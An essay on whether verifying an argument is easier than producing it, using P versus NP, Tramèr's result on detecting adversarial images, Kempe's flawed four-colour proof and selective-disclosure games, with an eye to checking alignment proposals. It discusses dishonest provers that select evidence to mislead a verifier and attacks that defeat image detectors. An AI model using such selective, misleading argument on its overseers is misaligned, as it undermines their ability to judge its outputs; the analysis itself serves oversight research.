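If P = NP, every such verifier that accepts short arguments would give an efficient solver. The question "Can this beginning be completed into a submission that the verifier accepts?" is in NP, because the rest of the submission is a certificate for "yes". If P = NP, a program could answer it in polynomial time. A searcher could then use that program to build an acceptable submission bit by bit, as in Botta and colleagues' example, without trying all 2ⁿ candidates.

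If P ≠ NP, premise 4 is false as a general principle. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem, where the task is to select weights from a list so that they add up to exactly a given total. With weights of 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 and a total of 95, selecting 14, 23 and 58 works, which anyone can check by adding. Five weights allow only 32 selections, but each further weight doubles the number. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program finds a working selection for every list that has one. Some lists have several such selections, so in this example a sound verifier is one that accepts only selections that work.

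This guarantee is only that every fast program fails on some lists, and those lists may be rare or of no practical interest. Computational Complexity argues that AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. P ≠ NP also wouldn't establish that factoring is hard, because factoring could have a fast algorithm even if the knapsack problem does not. Conversely, P = NP might change little in practice because, as unwire.hk reports, citing *Nature*, a polynomial-time algorithm can still need too much computing to be usable.

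P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee completeness either. A working selection proves that the answer to "Is there a selection that adds up to 95?" is "yes". But if the answer is "no", the prover has to show that every selection fails, and there may be no short way to do this. Krajíček's *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* cites a result by Cook and Reckhow about tautologies, which are formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. They showed that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates, if and only if no proof system for propositional logic has reasonably short proofs of all tautologies. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, then for some tasks no efficient verifier can accept an argument for every right answer.

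Factoring doesn't have this problem. A full list of a number's prime factors settles whether it has a factor in a given range, whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and fast tests can confirm that the listed factors are prime. So factoring has an efficient verifier that is both complete and sound, which makes it a cleaner counterexample to premise 4 than knapsack. But the only evidence that factoring is hard is that people have searched extensively for a fast method and have not published one.

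Proving that no fast method exists is difficult because a fast algorithm doesn't have to search through possible answers. *Computational Complexity* gives a fanciful example about finding a group of k points in a network that are all connected to each other. One could compute the eigenvalues of the network's matrix, and perhaps the group exists whenever certain pairs of eigenvalues differ by enough. This doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every idea of this kind. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) criticises a claimed proof that nothing much better than exhaustive search can decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Allender and Williams object that the proof relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

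According to Computational Complexity, there was no viable approach to the P versus NP problem in June 2026. That may have changed on 23 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that doesn't imply it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Computer proof checkers had accepted Anthropic's proof, but according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it.

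A proof of P ≠ NP would show that someone can have a fully reliable way to check answers and no efficient way to find them. But the proof would concern verifiers that are efficient programs, so we would learn little from it about informal arguments. Whether the same gap exists for legal opinions or alignment proposals depends on whether anyone can build a sound verifier for them and on how hard they are to produce.

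### Every solver is also a verifier

Conversely, a solver can act as a fully robust verifier by ignoring the argument and comparing the submitted answer with its own. The only extra work is the comparison, so checking never has to be harder than solving, provided we are free to choose the *proof system*, meaning the rule for which arguments count as acceptable.

Together with the search, this limits the gap between solving and checking on both sides. Let s be the least computation needed to solve a question, c the least needed for a fully robust check, and N the number of possible submissions. Ignoring the computation used to write and compare answers, c is at most s, and s is at most N × c. When N is 4, checking takes between a quarter of the computation needed for solving and the full amount. When N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the inequalities allow almost any gap, and determining its size requires facts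 about the particular task.

The free choice of proof system matters here. If a journal tells its referee to accept only papers in which every step is valid, a referee who already knows that the theorem is true still has to read all 55 pages, which could take her longer than writing a short proof of her own. The same freedom explains some cases where checking seems harder than producing. Anyone can make a number with exactly two large prime factors by multiplying two large primes. A reader who receives only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has this form except by factoring it. The reader's task is hard only because the maker withheld the primes. If the proof system allows the maker to send them, the reader can multiply them and test that each is prime.

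### Detecting an attack and classifying the input

The 2ⁿ search takes a huge amount of computation, but a similar reduction can matter even when nobody could run it, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows for image classifiers. Attackers can fool these classifiers by changing an image slightly. A robust classifier has to label the changed image correctly. A *detector*'s task looks easier because it may instead reject the image as suspicious, much as a referee may reject a proof without saying whether the theorem is true.

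The theorem uses a distance between images, such as the largest change in brightness of any pixel. Let x be an original image with the right label y. A detector is robust on x at distance ε if it labels x as y and, for every image within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can construct a classifier that gives the right label to every image within ε/2 of x.

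Given a possibly altered image z, the classifier first runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector doesn't reject, and outputs the label the detector gives to that image. If there is none, the classifier outputs a random label.

To see why this works, suppose z is within ε/2 of x. If the detector gives z a label, the label must be y, because z is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search will find at least one image that it accepts, since x itself is within ε/2 of z. The search may find some other image z′ first. But by the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

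d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So z′ is also within the range where the detector never gives a wrong label, and the classifier outputs y. The classifier therefore fails at ε/2 only on images where the detector fails at ε, so its error rate under attack is no higher than the detector's.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors can't turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct one error by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr also proves a converse for images. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any image within ε/2 of one it labels differently.

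He then looked at 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, although the papers didn't claim such a breakthrough. One detector, which Miller and colleagues published in 2019, was supposedly right on 75% of images under attacks of size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier that is right on 75% under attacks of size 1.45, where the best known classifier was right on 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

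Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing. The implied classifier would therefore be surprising even though searching all nearby images is infeasible. Existing training methods can already make a classifier robust on every image in a standard training set, but the classifier still fails on new images. For one artificial task, other researchers had proved that robustness takes more examples however much computing is available. Tramèr's classifier uses the trained detector as it is and needs no more examples, only more computing when it labels an image. Nobody knew how to gain that much robustness from computing alone, so the 12 papers' claims about their detectors deserved the same suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier.

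The proof has the same form as the search over submissions. In both, the search range contains something acceptable, and anything the search finds there has the right label or answer. Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims, and claims about verifiers can be checked the same way. Suppose someone claims to have trained a fully robust verifier of medical diagnoses on 10,000 graded arguments, and that it works from the text alone. Her claim implies that the grades, together with what the model already knew, contain enough information to diagnose every case in the task correctly, given unlimited computing. Experts who doubt that any solver could learn so much from this data have the same reason to doubt the verifier.

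The analogy fails because we have no suitable distance between arguments. Tramèr's classifier starts from an image close to one that the detector labels correctly, so it only needs to search nearby, whereas someone solving a problem starts from the question alone. One could measure distance by the number of words one would have to change to turn one argument into another, which does satisfy the triangle inequality. But a dishonest prover can write something that resembles no correct argument, and adding "not" to a correct argument can reverse its conclusion. Tramèr points out that his proof already fails for some attacks on images, such as stickers whose size people measure by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because that measure violates the triangle inequality. Without a suitable distance, we are left with the search through all 2ⁿ submissions.

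His reason for taking an inefficient reduction seriously also depends on the task. Factoring needs no data beyond the number itself, so computing power is the only scarce resource. Trial division would eventually factor any RSA key, so it is no surprise that a verifier plus unlimited search could too. The reduction is more informative about tasks where people have to learn good judgement from examples, as they do in many tasks that call for informal arguments.

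### Three senses of "must know"

The claim that a robust verifier must have the answer can mean that it has the answer before it reads the argument, that it gets the answer by reading, or that someone needed the answer to build it. A login page illustrates all three. When you set up an account, a well-designed page applies a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse to your password, and stores the output instead of the password. When you log in, it applies the same function to whatever you type and compares the outputs. The page has no practical way to produce the password before you log in, but it has the password once you type it correctly. You also had to supply the password when the account was set up.

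The argument about robust verifiers assumes that the verifier has the answer before reading, because only then would every check include the work of solving the task. This assumption is nearly true when the verifier judges bare answers and only a few are possible, because it can find the right one in a few checks. It is false for factoring, unless someone finds a way to factor numbers about as quickly as we can multiply them.

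Every sound verifier provides knowledge *after reading*. If a reader knows that the verifier is sound and sees it accept 83 and 97, she can conclude that these are the factors of 8051. The gap remains, because the prover found the factors. She also doesn't need to understand much to draw this conclusion. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it. If they are right about the proof, they know the answer without the insight they expected a solution to bring.

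Knowledge needed *to build the verifier* is harder to dismiss, and participants in the discussion of Leike's post disagreed about it. One saw "basically no question" that people can recognise a good encryption system more easily than they can devise one. The sceptic replied with the example of AES, a widely used cipher that doesn't depend on factoring. Before anyone could recognise a good cipher, researchers had to discover the attacks it must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how changes in a message affect its encrypted form. The sceptic guessed that designing AES took on the order of 10% of the effort that had gone into acquiring this background knowledge. People still can't fully recognise a good cipher, because nobody can prove that AES is secure against attacks not yet discovered. The sceptic suggested that if they learned how to do that, finding a secure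 cipher would be trivial compared with the earlier work.

Suppose the guess is right, and that learning to recognise good ciphers took 100 units of effort and designing AES took another 10. Starting from nothing, a designer needs 110 units, and a reviewer needs 100 plus the effort of the check itself. Even if the check takes no effort, the reviewer needs only about 9% less than the designer. So for a single cipher, the sceptic has a good case that learning to check is most of the work of solving.

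But the 100 units are needed only once. If the same knowledge is enough to judge ten ciphers, designing all ten takes 200 units in total, while checking them takes 100 units plus the work of ten checks. For factoring, the same multiplication rule works for every number, so building the verifier adds negligible work per question. The AES example is therefore a better guide to alignment research if reviewers have to discover from scratch how each new proposal can fail than if they can reuse what they learned from earlier ones.

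How easily someone with a perfect verifier could find a secure cipher depends on how common secure ciphers are among the designs people can write. If one in a thousand is secure, they would find one after about a thousand checks. A proportion that high is plausible for ciphers, though the sceptic gave no estimate. Correct answers are far rarer for some other tasks. Someone trying to factor RSA-260 with a perfect verifier of candidate factors would still have about 10¹²⁷ primes to try.

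The knowledge in the AES example also differs from the answer. A cryptographer can know every attack that a cipher has to withstand without yet having one that does. Solvers and verifiers both need such knowledge, which could explain a correlation between solving and checking ability in language models even if no verifier had the answer before reading the argument.

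## Flawed reasoning and false conclusions

According to premise 3, a verifier that rejects a convincing argument for a wrong answer must know the right answer. But an argument's reasoning may contain a *flaw*, meaning a false premise or a step that does not follow, and its conclusion may be false. Either can occur without the other, so there are four cases.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
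|---|---|---|
| **Flaw** | Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem | Zeno's argument that Achilles never catches the tortoise |
| **No flaw** | Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | Ten heads picked from 100 tosses of a fair coin, as evidence that the coin favours heads |

A sound verifier has to reject everything in the right-hand column. It could do this by comparing each conclusion with the correct answer, or by rejecting every argument that contains a flaw, whether or not the conclusion is true. The second policy works if the bottom right cell is empty. That cell is empty in deductive reasoning, because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. The policy also rejects flawed arguments for right answers, such as Kempe's, which is harmless as long as the verifier accepts some other argument for each right answer.

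### Kempe's proof and Heawood's objection

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. He supposed that some map needs five colours and considered such a map with the fewest possible countries. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If we take that country out, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. We then put the country back and have to colour it, which is only difficult if its neighbours already use all four colours.

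Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and collected every country he could reach by passing only through red and green ones. Mathematicians now call such a collection a Kempe chain. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, we can swap red and green throughout it. Countries that share a border still have different colours, because any country that touches the chain from outside is blue or yellow. The red neighbour is now green, so the missing country can be red.

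If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it forms a closed ring with the missing country that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow countries can't cross the ring, so we can swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side without affecting the yellow neighbour. The missing country can then be blue.

With five neighbours, one colour must appear twice. Theorem of the Day gives the order red, blue, green, yellow, blue. In the hard case, one chain connects the red neighbour to the green one and another connects it to the yellow one, so no single swap frees red and both blue neighbours have to change colour. The red-green ring separates the first blue neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe swapped blue and yellow in the first blue neighbour's chain. The red-yellow ring separates the second blue neighbour from the green one, so he swapped blue and green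 in the second blue neighbour's chain. This seems to leave blue free for the missing country.

Each swap is valid alone, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that making both at once is not always valid, as *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* recounts. The two rings can cross at a red country, and the two chains that Kempe recoloured can then touch. If a yellow country in one chain borders a green country in the other, both turn blue. Making the swaps one after the other can also fail, because the first can break the ring that the second depends on.

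Heawood did not know whether the four colour theorem was true when he found the flaw in Kempe's proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced the first accepted proof in 1976, according to Tom Rocks Maths' *The 4 Colours of a Proof* (2026). Heawood objected with a map on which Kempe's instructions fail, though four colours are enough for that map too, since the theorem is true. To find the flaw, he had to follow the instructions and notice that two neighbouring countries had the same colour. Someone who knew that the theorem was true and judged proofs only by their conclusions would have accepted Kempe's proof.

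Finding the flaw also took much less work than solving the problem. Kempe's proof stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw, but mathematicians needed another 86 to prove the theorem, even though Theorem of the Day says that the defective proof contained the essence of the eventual one. Kempe tried to show that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, and that no such country can appear in a smallest counterexample. His argument for the second claim failed only for countries with five neighbours. The later proof kept his plan but replaced the single countries with larger groups of countries, which Appel and Haken needed a computer to check. Heawood used Kempe's argument to prove a weaker theorem, that five colours are always enough. With five colours available, a country with five neighbours is difficult only if its neighbours all have different colours, and then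 one colour swap frees a colour for it.

A defender of premise 3 could fairly reply that Kempe's proof was not convincing enough to count, because premise 1 concerns imitations that survive every check short of solving the problem, and Kempe's didn't. But then a famous proof that misled mathematicians for eleven years is not an example of what premise 1 describes. The defender needs other examples, which may be hard to identify because we only know about the flaws that somebody found. For the same reason, Heawood's success doesn't show that readers can find every flaw without knowing the answer.

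### Arguments that prove too much

A reader can also show that an argument contains a flaw without locating it. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a claimed proof that P ≠ NP. According to MIT News, Scott Aaronson only had time to glance through it, but announced that he would mortgage his house and pay $200,000 if it was correct. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson writes that the clearest reason for doubt was that Deolalikar hadn't explained why his approach didn't also prove that some easy problems are hard.

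The problem at issue was 3SAT, which involves deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of requirements. Each requirement offers three alternatives, such as "invite Alice, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Nobody knows a fast algorithm for 3SAT, and if P ≠ NP there is none. 2SAT is easy because each requirement offers only two alternatives. Rejecting one forces you to take the other, and following these consequences soon leads to a solution or a contradiction. So a proof that 3SAT is hard must use a feature of 3SAT that 2SAT lacks.

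Many claimed proofs that P ≠ NP do not distinguish 3SAT from 2SAT. A commenter on an earlier blog post by Aaronson, who had reviewed such papers, described the typical argument. There are exponentially many possible solutions, and ruling out each one takes at least some fixed amount of time, so the search takes exponential time. This reasoning does not depend on clauses having three literals, so if it were valid, it would also prove that 2SAT takes exponential time, which is false. The reader can therefore conclude that the reasoning is flawed, whether or not P = NP. In this case the flaw is easy to find, because the argument assumes that solutions must be ruled out one at a time, while an algorithm can rule out a huge number in one step.

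Suppose w is an argument for a claim C, and replacing one of its terms throughout, such as "3SAT" with "2SAT", gives an argument w′ for another claim C′. Suppose also that if w has no flaw, then w′ has none either. If C′ is false, w′ must have a flaw, and so must w. A reader who knows that C′ is false and that the reasoning carries over can therefore reject w without knowing whether C is true.

The commenter also remembered an author who tried to answer this objection by saying that his key lemma held for 3SAT but was false for 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That explains why the lemma *must* fail for 2SAT, but not which step of its proof fails. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson lists an author's inability to answer this question first and says it has probably been the most important check historically.

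Other experts did find specific problems in Deolalikar's proof. Lipton (2010), in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof*, published an objection by Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic the proof relied on. Deolalikar had restricted his logical language so much that it could no longer express every problem in P. Showing that this language can't express 3SAT therefore doesn't rule out every fast algorithm for 3SAT. Lipton noted that most readers had been concentrating on the easy variants 2SAT and XOR-SAT rather than on this part of the proof.

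Most computer scientists believed Deolalikar's conclusion, that P ≠ NP, but still rejected his argument. They didn't know whether the conclusion was true, and Aaronson had bet against the proof before anyone published Immerman's objection. Rejecting an argument can therefore be justified without knowing the right answer.

A dishonest prover can hide the supposed difference between 3SAT and 2SAT in a long technical step, where it is hard to tell whether the reasoning carries over. Passing the test is also poor evidence that an argument is correct. Aaronson includes the test in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* but warns that a paper can pass all ten tests and still be wrong.

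A dishonest prover who knew about some of the signs on that list could avoid them. Aaronson jokes that checking whether the authors used TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics, catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but a dishonest prover can use TeX too. The check would also wrongly flag important papers that David Deutsch and Lov Grover wrote without TeX. By contrast, better presentation can't correct a paper that proves a false claim about 2SAT.

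Tramèr quotes Aaronson's warning about approaches that yield "something much stronger and maybe even false", and applies it to image detectors. The test gave strong evidence that the detectors' claims were wrong, but not proof, because nobody had shown that classifiers as good as the claims implied are impossible. The evidence is more convincing because the test did not flag *certified* detectors, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Their best results match what Tramèr's theorem predicts from the best certified classifiers, in one case to within three percentage points.

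### Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is false

Premise 3 does describe some rejections. The British philosopher G. E. Moore considered sceptical arguments that we know nothing about the world around us. One such argument is that you can't rule out that you are dreaming, and if you can't rule this out, you don't know that you are holding a pencil. Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew there was a pencil in front of him than of the sceptic's premises. He concluded that at least one premise was false, and he didn't have to say which.

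Doubting an argument's premises because its conclusion is implausible can be good reasoning. If the premises together entail the conclusion, the probability that they are all true can't exceed the probability of the conclusion. Suppose you give a conclusion a 1% chance of being true, and it follows validly from three premises. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at least 99%. The three premises' chances of being false must add up to at least 99%, so at least one premise has a 33% or greater chance of being false. You therefore can't consistently be 90% confident in each premise, but you can't tell from this calculation which one to doubt.

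People rejected Zeno's paradoxes in the same way. Suppose Achilles runs at ten metres per second, and a tortoise with a 100-metre start moves at one metre per second. By the time Achilles reaches the tortoise's starting point, it is ten metres ahead. When he has covered those ten metres, it is one metre ahead, and so on. Zeno concluded that Achilles never catches up, because he always has another stage to complete. Anyone who has watched a race knows this is wrong. The standard modern explanation is that infinitely many stages can take a finite time, since 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … is about 11.1 seconds. Mathematicians did not have a rigorous theory of such sums until the nineteenth century, but people were right to reject the conclusion long before that.

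You can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Casting out nines, for example, can show that a 900-digit total is wrong without showing what the total should be. But a fully robust verifier that rejected arguments only by recognising that their answers were wrong would have to recognise every wrong answer, whatever argument came with it. It could then judge answers on their own, and the arguments would help it only by supplying candidate answers. Premise 3 is true of this verifier.

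Someone who has already solved a problem can sometimes reject a paper without reading it, because they know its conclusion is false. Aaronson spent four months proving a lower bound for the collision problem, where the task is to find two inputs that give the same output. Once or twice afterwards, he could reject a paper without reading it because its claimed result violated the bound. He had solved the relevant problem first, and according to premise 3, all robust verification must work this way.

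A counterexample can leave a dispute unresolved if it doesn't show where the original proof fails. In 1998 Carlos Simpson claimed to have a counterexample to the main result of a 1989 paper by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky. Simpson did not identify an error in their proof, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their paper or his. Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure until 2013 that they were right. If Simpson had identified a specific flaw, they could have checked that part of their own proof instead of having to trust his work over theirs.

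Rejecting an argument for external reasons can also harm completeness. Tom Rocks Maths reports that many mathematicians at first rejected Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, and that others would not report on it because they feared it was flawed like many earlier attempts. Their caution was understandable after Kempe's flawed proof, but the theorem was true. A verifier that rejects every proof of a claim because earlier proofs failed will avoid accepting wrong proofs of it, but will also reject any correct one.

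### Misleading arguments

Outside deduction, an argument can have true premises and reasonable steps but a false conclusion. Such a *misleading argument* contains no flaw, unlike the arguments with false conclusions discussed so far. For example, a doctor may reasonably infer influenza from a patient's symptoms when the patient has a rare disease that causes the same symptoms.

The philosopher John Pollock studied this kind of reasoning, which is called *defeasible*. A defeasible reason supports a conclusion but can lose its force when we learn more, even if everything we believed at first was true. Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. Suppose a wall looks red to you, and you conclude that it is red. If the person who painted it tells you that it is white, you have a reason to think your conclusion is false, which Pollock called a *rebutting* defeater. If you learn instead that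 a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an *undercutting* defeater. The wall might still be red, but its looking red is now only weak evidence that it is.

Premise 3 does not account for undercutting defeaters. A verifier who learns about the lamp can reject the argument from the wall's appearance without knowing the wall's colour, but she has to know how the evidence came about.

A coin example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and a prover wants us to believe that it is biased. He tosses it 100 times and shows us a recording of ten of the tosses, all heads. The recording is genuine and he says nothing false. If we treat the ten tosses as the only ones, the probability of ten heads is 0.8¹⁰ for the biased coin and 0.5¹⁰ for the fair one. The ratio is 1.6¹⁰, so the evidence seems to favour the biased coin by about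 110 to 1.

But the prover chose which tosses to show. If he shows ten heads whenever he has at least ten, we should compare the probability of getting at least ten heads from each coin. In 100 tosses, a fair coin has less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of giving fewer than ten heads. He could almost certainly have shown us ten heads with either coin, so the recording favours neither. The strength of ten heads as evidence depends on how many tosses he had to choose from.

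| Tosses the prover made | How strongly ten selected heads favour the biased coin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 110 to 1 |
| 12 | 29 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 to 1 |

Someone who knows that there were 100 tosses can reject the argument without knowing which coin the prover used. She can also ask for better evidence. If she chooses ten of the 100 positions at random and the prover then has to show her those tosses, ten heads do favour the biased coin by 110 to 1. If she asks for all 100 tosses, a record with 50 heads and 50 tails would favour the fair coin by about five billion to one.

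This verifier handles premise 1 the same way as the verifier that rejects half-page proofs and accepts only long ones. A prover can show ten selected heads equally easily with either coin, so she always rejects them. She accepts only evidence that a prover with a fair coin is very unlikely to be able to supply. This works only if the prover can't forge the recordings.

Even the complete record can mislead her. A fair coin gives 67 heads or more in roughly one in 2,000 runs of 100 tosses, and such a record favours the biased coin. To reject this record from a fair coin but accept it from a biased one, she would need to know which coin the prover had, so premise 3 is true in this case. This shows that no verifier relying on such evidence can be *perfectly* sound, but not that checking is as hard as solving, because a solver working from the same tosses would also get the answer wrong. More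 tosses can make the probability of error as small as we like, but not zero.

### Evidence from interested parties

Economists have studied what people can learn from someone who wants to influence them and chooses what to show them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has data about a product. He can withhold some of it but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. His commission rises with the amount she buys, so he always wants her to think the quality is high.

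If a buyer can tell when a dealer is withholding something, she learns everything relevant. Suppose each used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, all equally common, and dealers show only scores above 5. When a dealer shows no score, the buyer estimates it at 3, the average of 1 to 5. Dealers whose cars scored 4 or 5 then do better by showing their scores. Silence now means a score of 3 or less, so a dealer with a 3 also does better by showing it. The same reasoning repeats until only a dealer with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing his score, and the buyer takes silence to mean a 1.

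Milgrom's general proof is short. Let x be all the salesman's data, r(x) his report and θ the quality of the product. He could always reveal everything, so in equilibrium his report must lead to an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

The buyer understands his strategy, so her estimates are right on average. Both sides therefore average to E[θ] over all possible data. Since one side is never smaller than the other and their averages are the same, they must be equal. So the report conceals nothing that would change her estimate.

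The buyer needs to know what the salesman wants and what data he could have shown her, but she doesn't need to know the product's quality in advance. The requirement about data is strict because it means, as Milgrom notes, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst he reported. She can no longer learn everything, but she isn't fooled, because she allows for the selection.

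*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this game on 414 students. A sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw N balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In red urns, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in yellow urns. The sender could show one ball in some versions of the game and three in others, and earned more if the receiver thought the urn was probably red. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had seen.

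When the sender had one ball and showed an A, receivers on average put the chance of a red urn at 82%. That is the correct figure if senders always show an A when they have one, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) is about 0.82. When the sender had 50 balls and showed one A, the average guess fell to 64%. If every sender had chosen the best ball, the right guess would have been about 50%, because even a yellow urn gives at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time.

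Part of this difference was justified, because not every sender chose the best ball. Farina and colleagues therefore calculated the best guesses given what senders actually did. For messages of the same quality, having 50 balls to choose from should have lowered guesses by about 26 points when the sender could show one ball, and by about 43 when the sender could show three. The actual reductions were 17 and 28 points. So the receivers understood that selection mattered but corrected for only about two-thirds of it, even in a simple game where they knew the rules and saw all the sender's balls after each round.

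Selection can make evidence more or less informative, depending on how much there is to choose from. When senders can show three balls, the theory predicts that the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess will be 0.69 if they have three balls to choose from, 0.84 if they have ten, and 0.22 if they have 50. With ten balls, a sender with a red urn can usually find three good ones, so three mediocre balls strongly suggest a yellow urn. With 50, almost any sender can find three good ones. As the number of available balls grows further, the predicted correlation falls to zero.

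Real senders with 50 balls conveyed more than this, largely because some were reluctant to deceive. Farina and colleagues classified 17% of the senders who could show three of 50 balls as "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. Receivers benefited from their honesty, but a fully robust verifier can't assume that senders will be honest.

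*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can get all the relevant information from people who want to influence her. If she reasons well about their strategies, and knows which variables matter and what the parties want, a single interested party may be enough. If she lacks this knowledge, competition between several parties is not generally enough. It can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each has a reason to supply what the others leave out.

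### Where nobody knows the selection rule

The coin verifier knew there were 100 tosses, and Milgrom's buyer knew what data the salesman could have shown her. Readers of philosophical arguments rarely know anything comparable. Suppose an author defends the principle that we should always do whatever produces the most welfare, and describes ten cases where it gives the verdict most people think is right. The author may be correct about what people think in all ten cases, but the reader doesn't know how many other cases the author considered and dropped, and there is no complete list she could ask for.

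She could assume, like Milgrom's buyer, that whatever the author left out is unfavourable. But every philosophical argument leaves out an unlimited number of cases, so she would have to reject all of them, including the correct ones. If she assumes that the missing cases resemble the ten she saw, anyone can persuade her of a false principle by finding ten cases that favour it. The experiment with urns suggests that she would be too trusting even if she knew how large the selection was.

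She can also think of cases herself, which is like choosing which tosses to see. Philosophers often refute principles this way. But she can choose only from the cases that occur to her, not at random from all possible cases, and if she and the author share an education and a culture, she may overlook the same cases he did. A prover that understands her better than she understands herself could select a principle whose counterexamples are unlikely to occur to her.

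Restating the argument as a deduction doesn't remove the difficulty. The author can make the principle a premise and derive his conclusion from it by valid steps. If the conclusion is false, the argument now contains a flaw, because the premise is false. But the reader still has to judge whether the premise is true from the same ten selected cases.

Testing whether an argument proves too much works in philosophy. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, because an existing being is greater than an imaginary one. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the greatest conceivable island. Gaunilo believed in God, so, like the experts who rejected Deolalikar's proof, he rejected an argument whose conclusion he accepted. But his objection settled less than theirs, because Anselm answered that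 his reasoning applied only to the greatest conceivable *being*, and philosophers still disagree about whether that answer succeeds and which step, if any, is wrong.

These tests need a related claim that everyone agrees is false, which can be hard to find in ethics. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He concluded that people in rich countries should give away far more than almost any of them do. Many readers respond as Moore did to the sceptic. They think the conclusion is too demanding and infer that one of Singer's premises must be false, often without saying which.

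The reply is less secure here than it was against Zeno. We can watch Achilles pass the tortoise without relying on Zeno's reasoning, but we can't observe how much people ought to give. Readers who find Singer's conclusion too demanding are relying on the moral intuitions that he says are mistaken, and they have a financial interest in rejecting it. Rejecting it protects them from a persuasive false conclusion if they are right, but if they are wrong, the same habit will make them reject every correct argument for an unwelcome moral claim.

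Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for open questions in ethics than for mathematics or coin tosses. Heawood could point to two neighbouring countries with the same colour, and the coin verifier could ask for the other 90 tosses. A reader who suspects that a moral argument selects its considerations to mislead her may have no similar check. Nobody has proved that she would need to know the right answer to reject every misleading argument, or described what else would be enough.

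## Checking an argument step by step

A purely deductive argument cannot mislead by what it leaves out, because true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion. So a verifier who accepts only deductive arguments seems to need only the ability to judge single steps. She could then reject every argument for a wrong answer without knowing the right one, and premise 3 would be false.

### Why soundness becomes local

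Suppose an argument is a numbered list of lines that ends with the answer. Each line is either a premise or names the earlier lines it follows from. A *local check* tests whether one line is a true premise or follows from the lines it names. The verifier accepts the argument only if every line passes. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that applies this requirement to the reasoning of language models. For a deduction in prose, the system has a model check only whether the claim follows from the stated premises by the stated rule.

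If the local checks are correct, the verifier is sound. Any argument for a wrong answer contains at least one false line, because its conclusion is false. Every line before the first false one is true. If the first false line is a premise, it fails the premise check. Otherwise, it was inferred only from true lines. A valid step can't lead from truths to a falsehood, so that inference is invalid and fails the check on steps.

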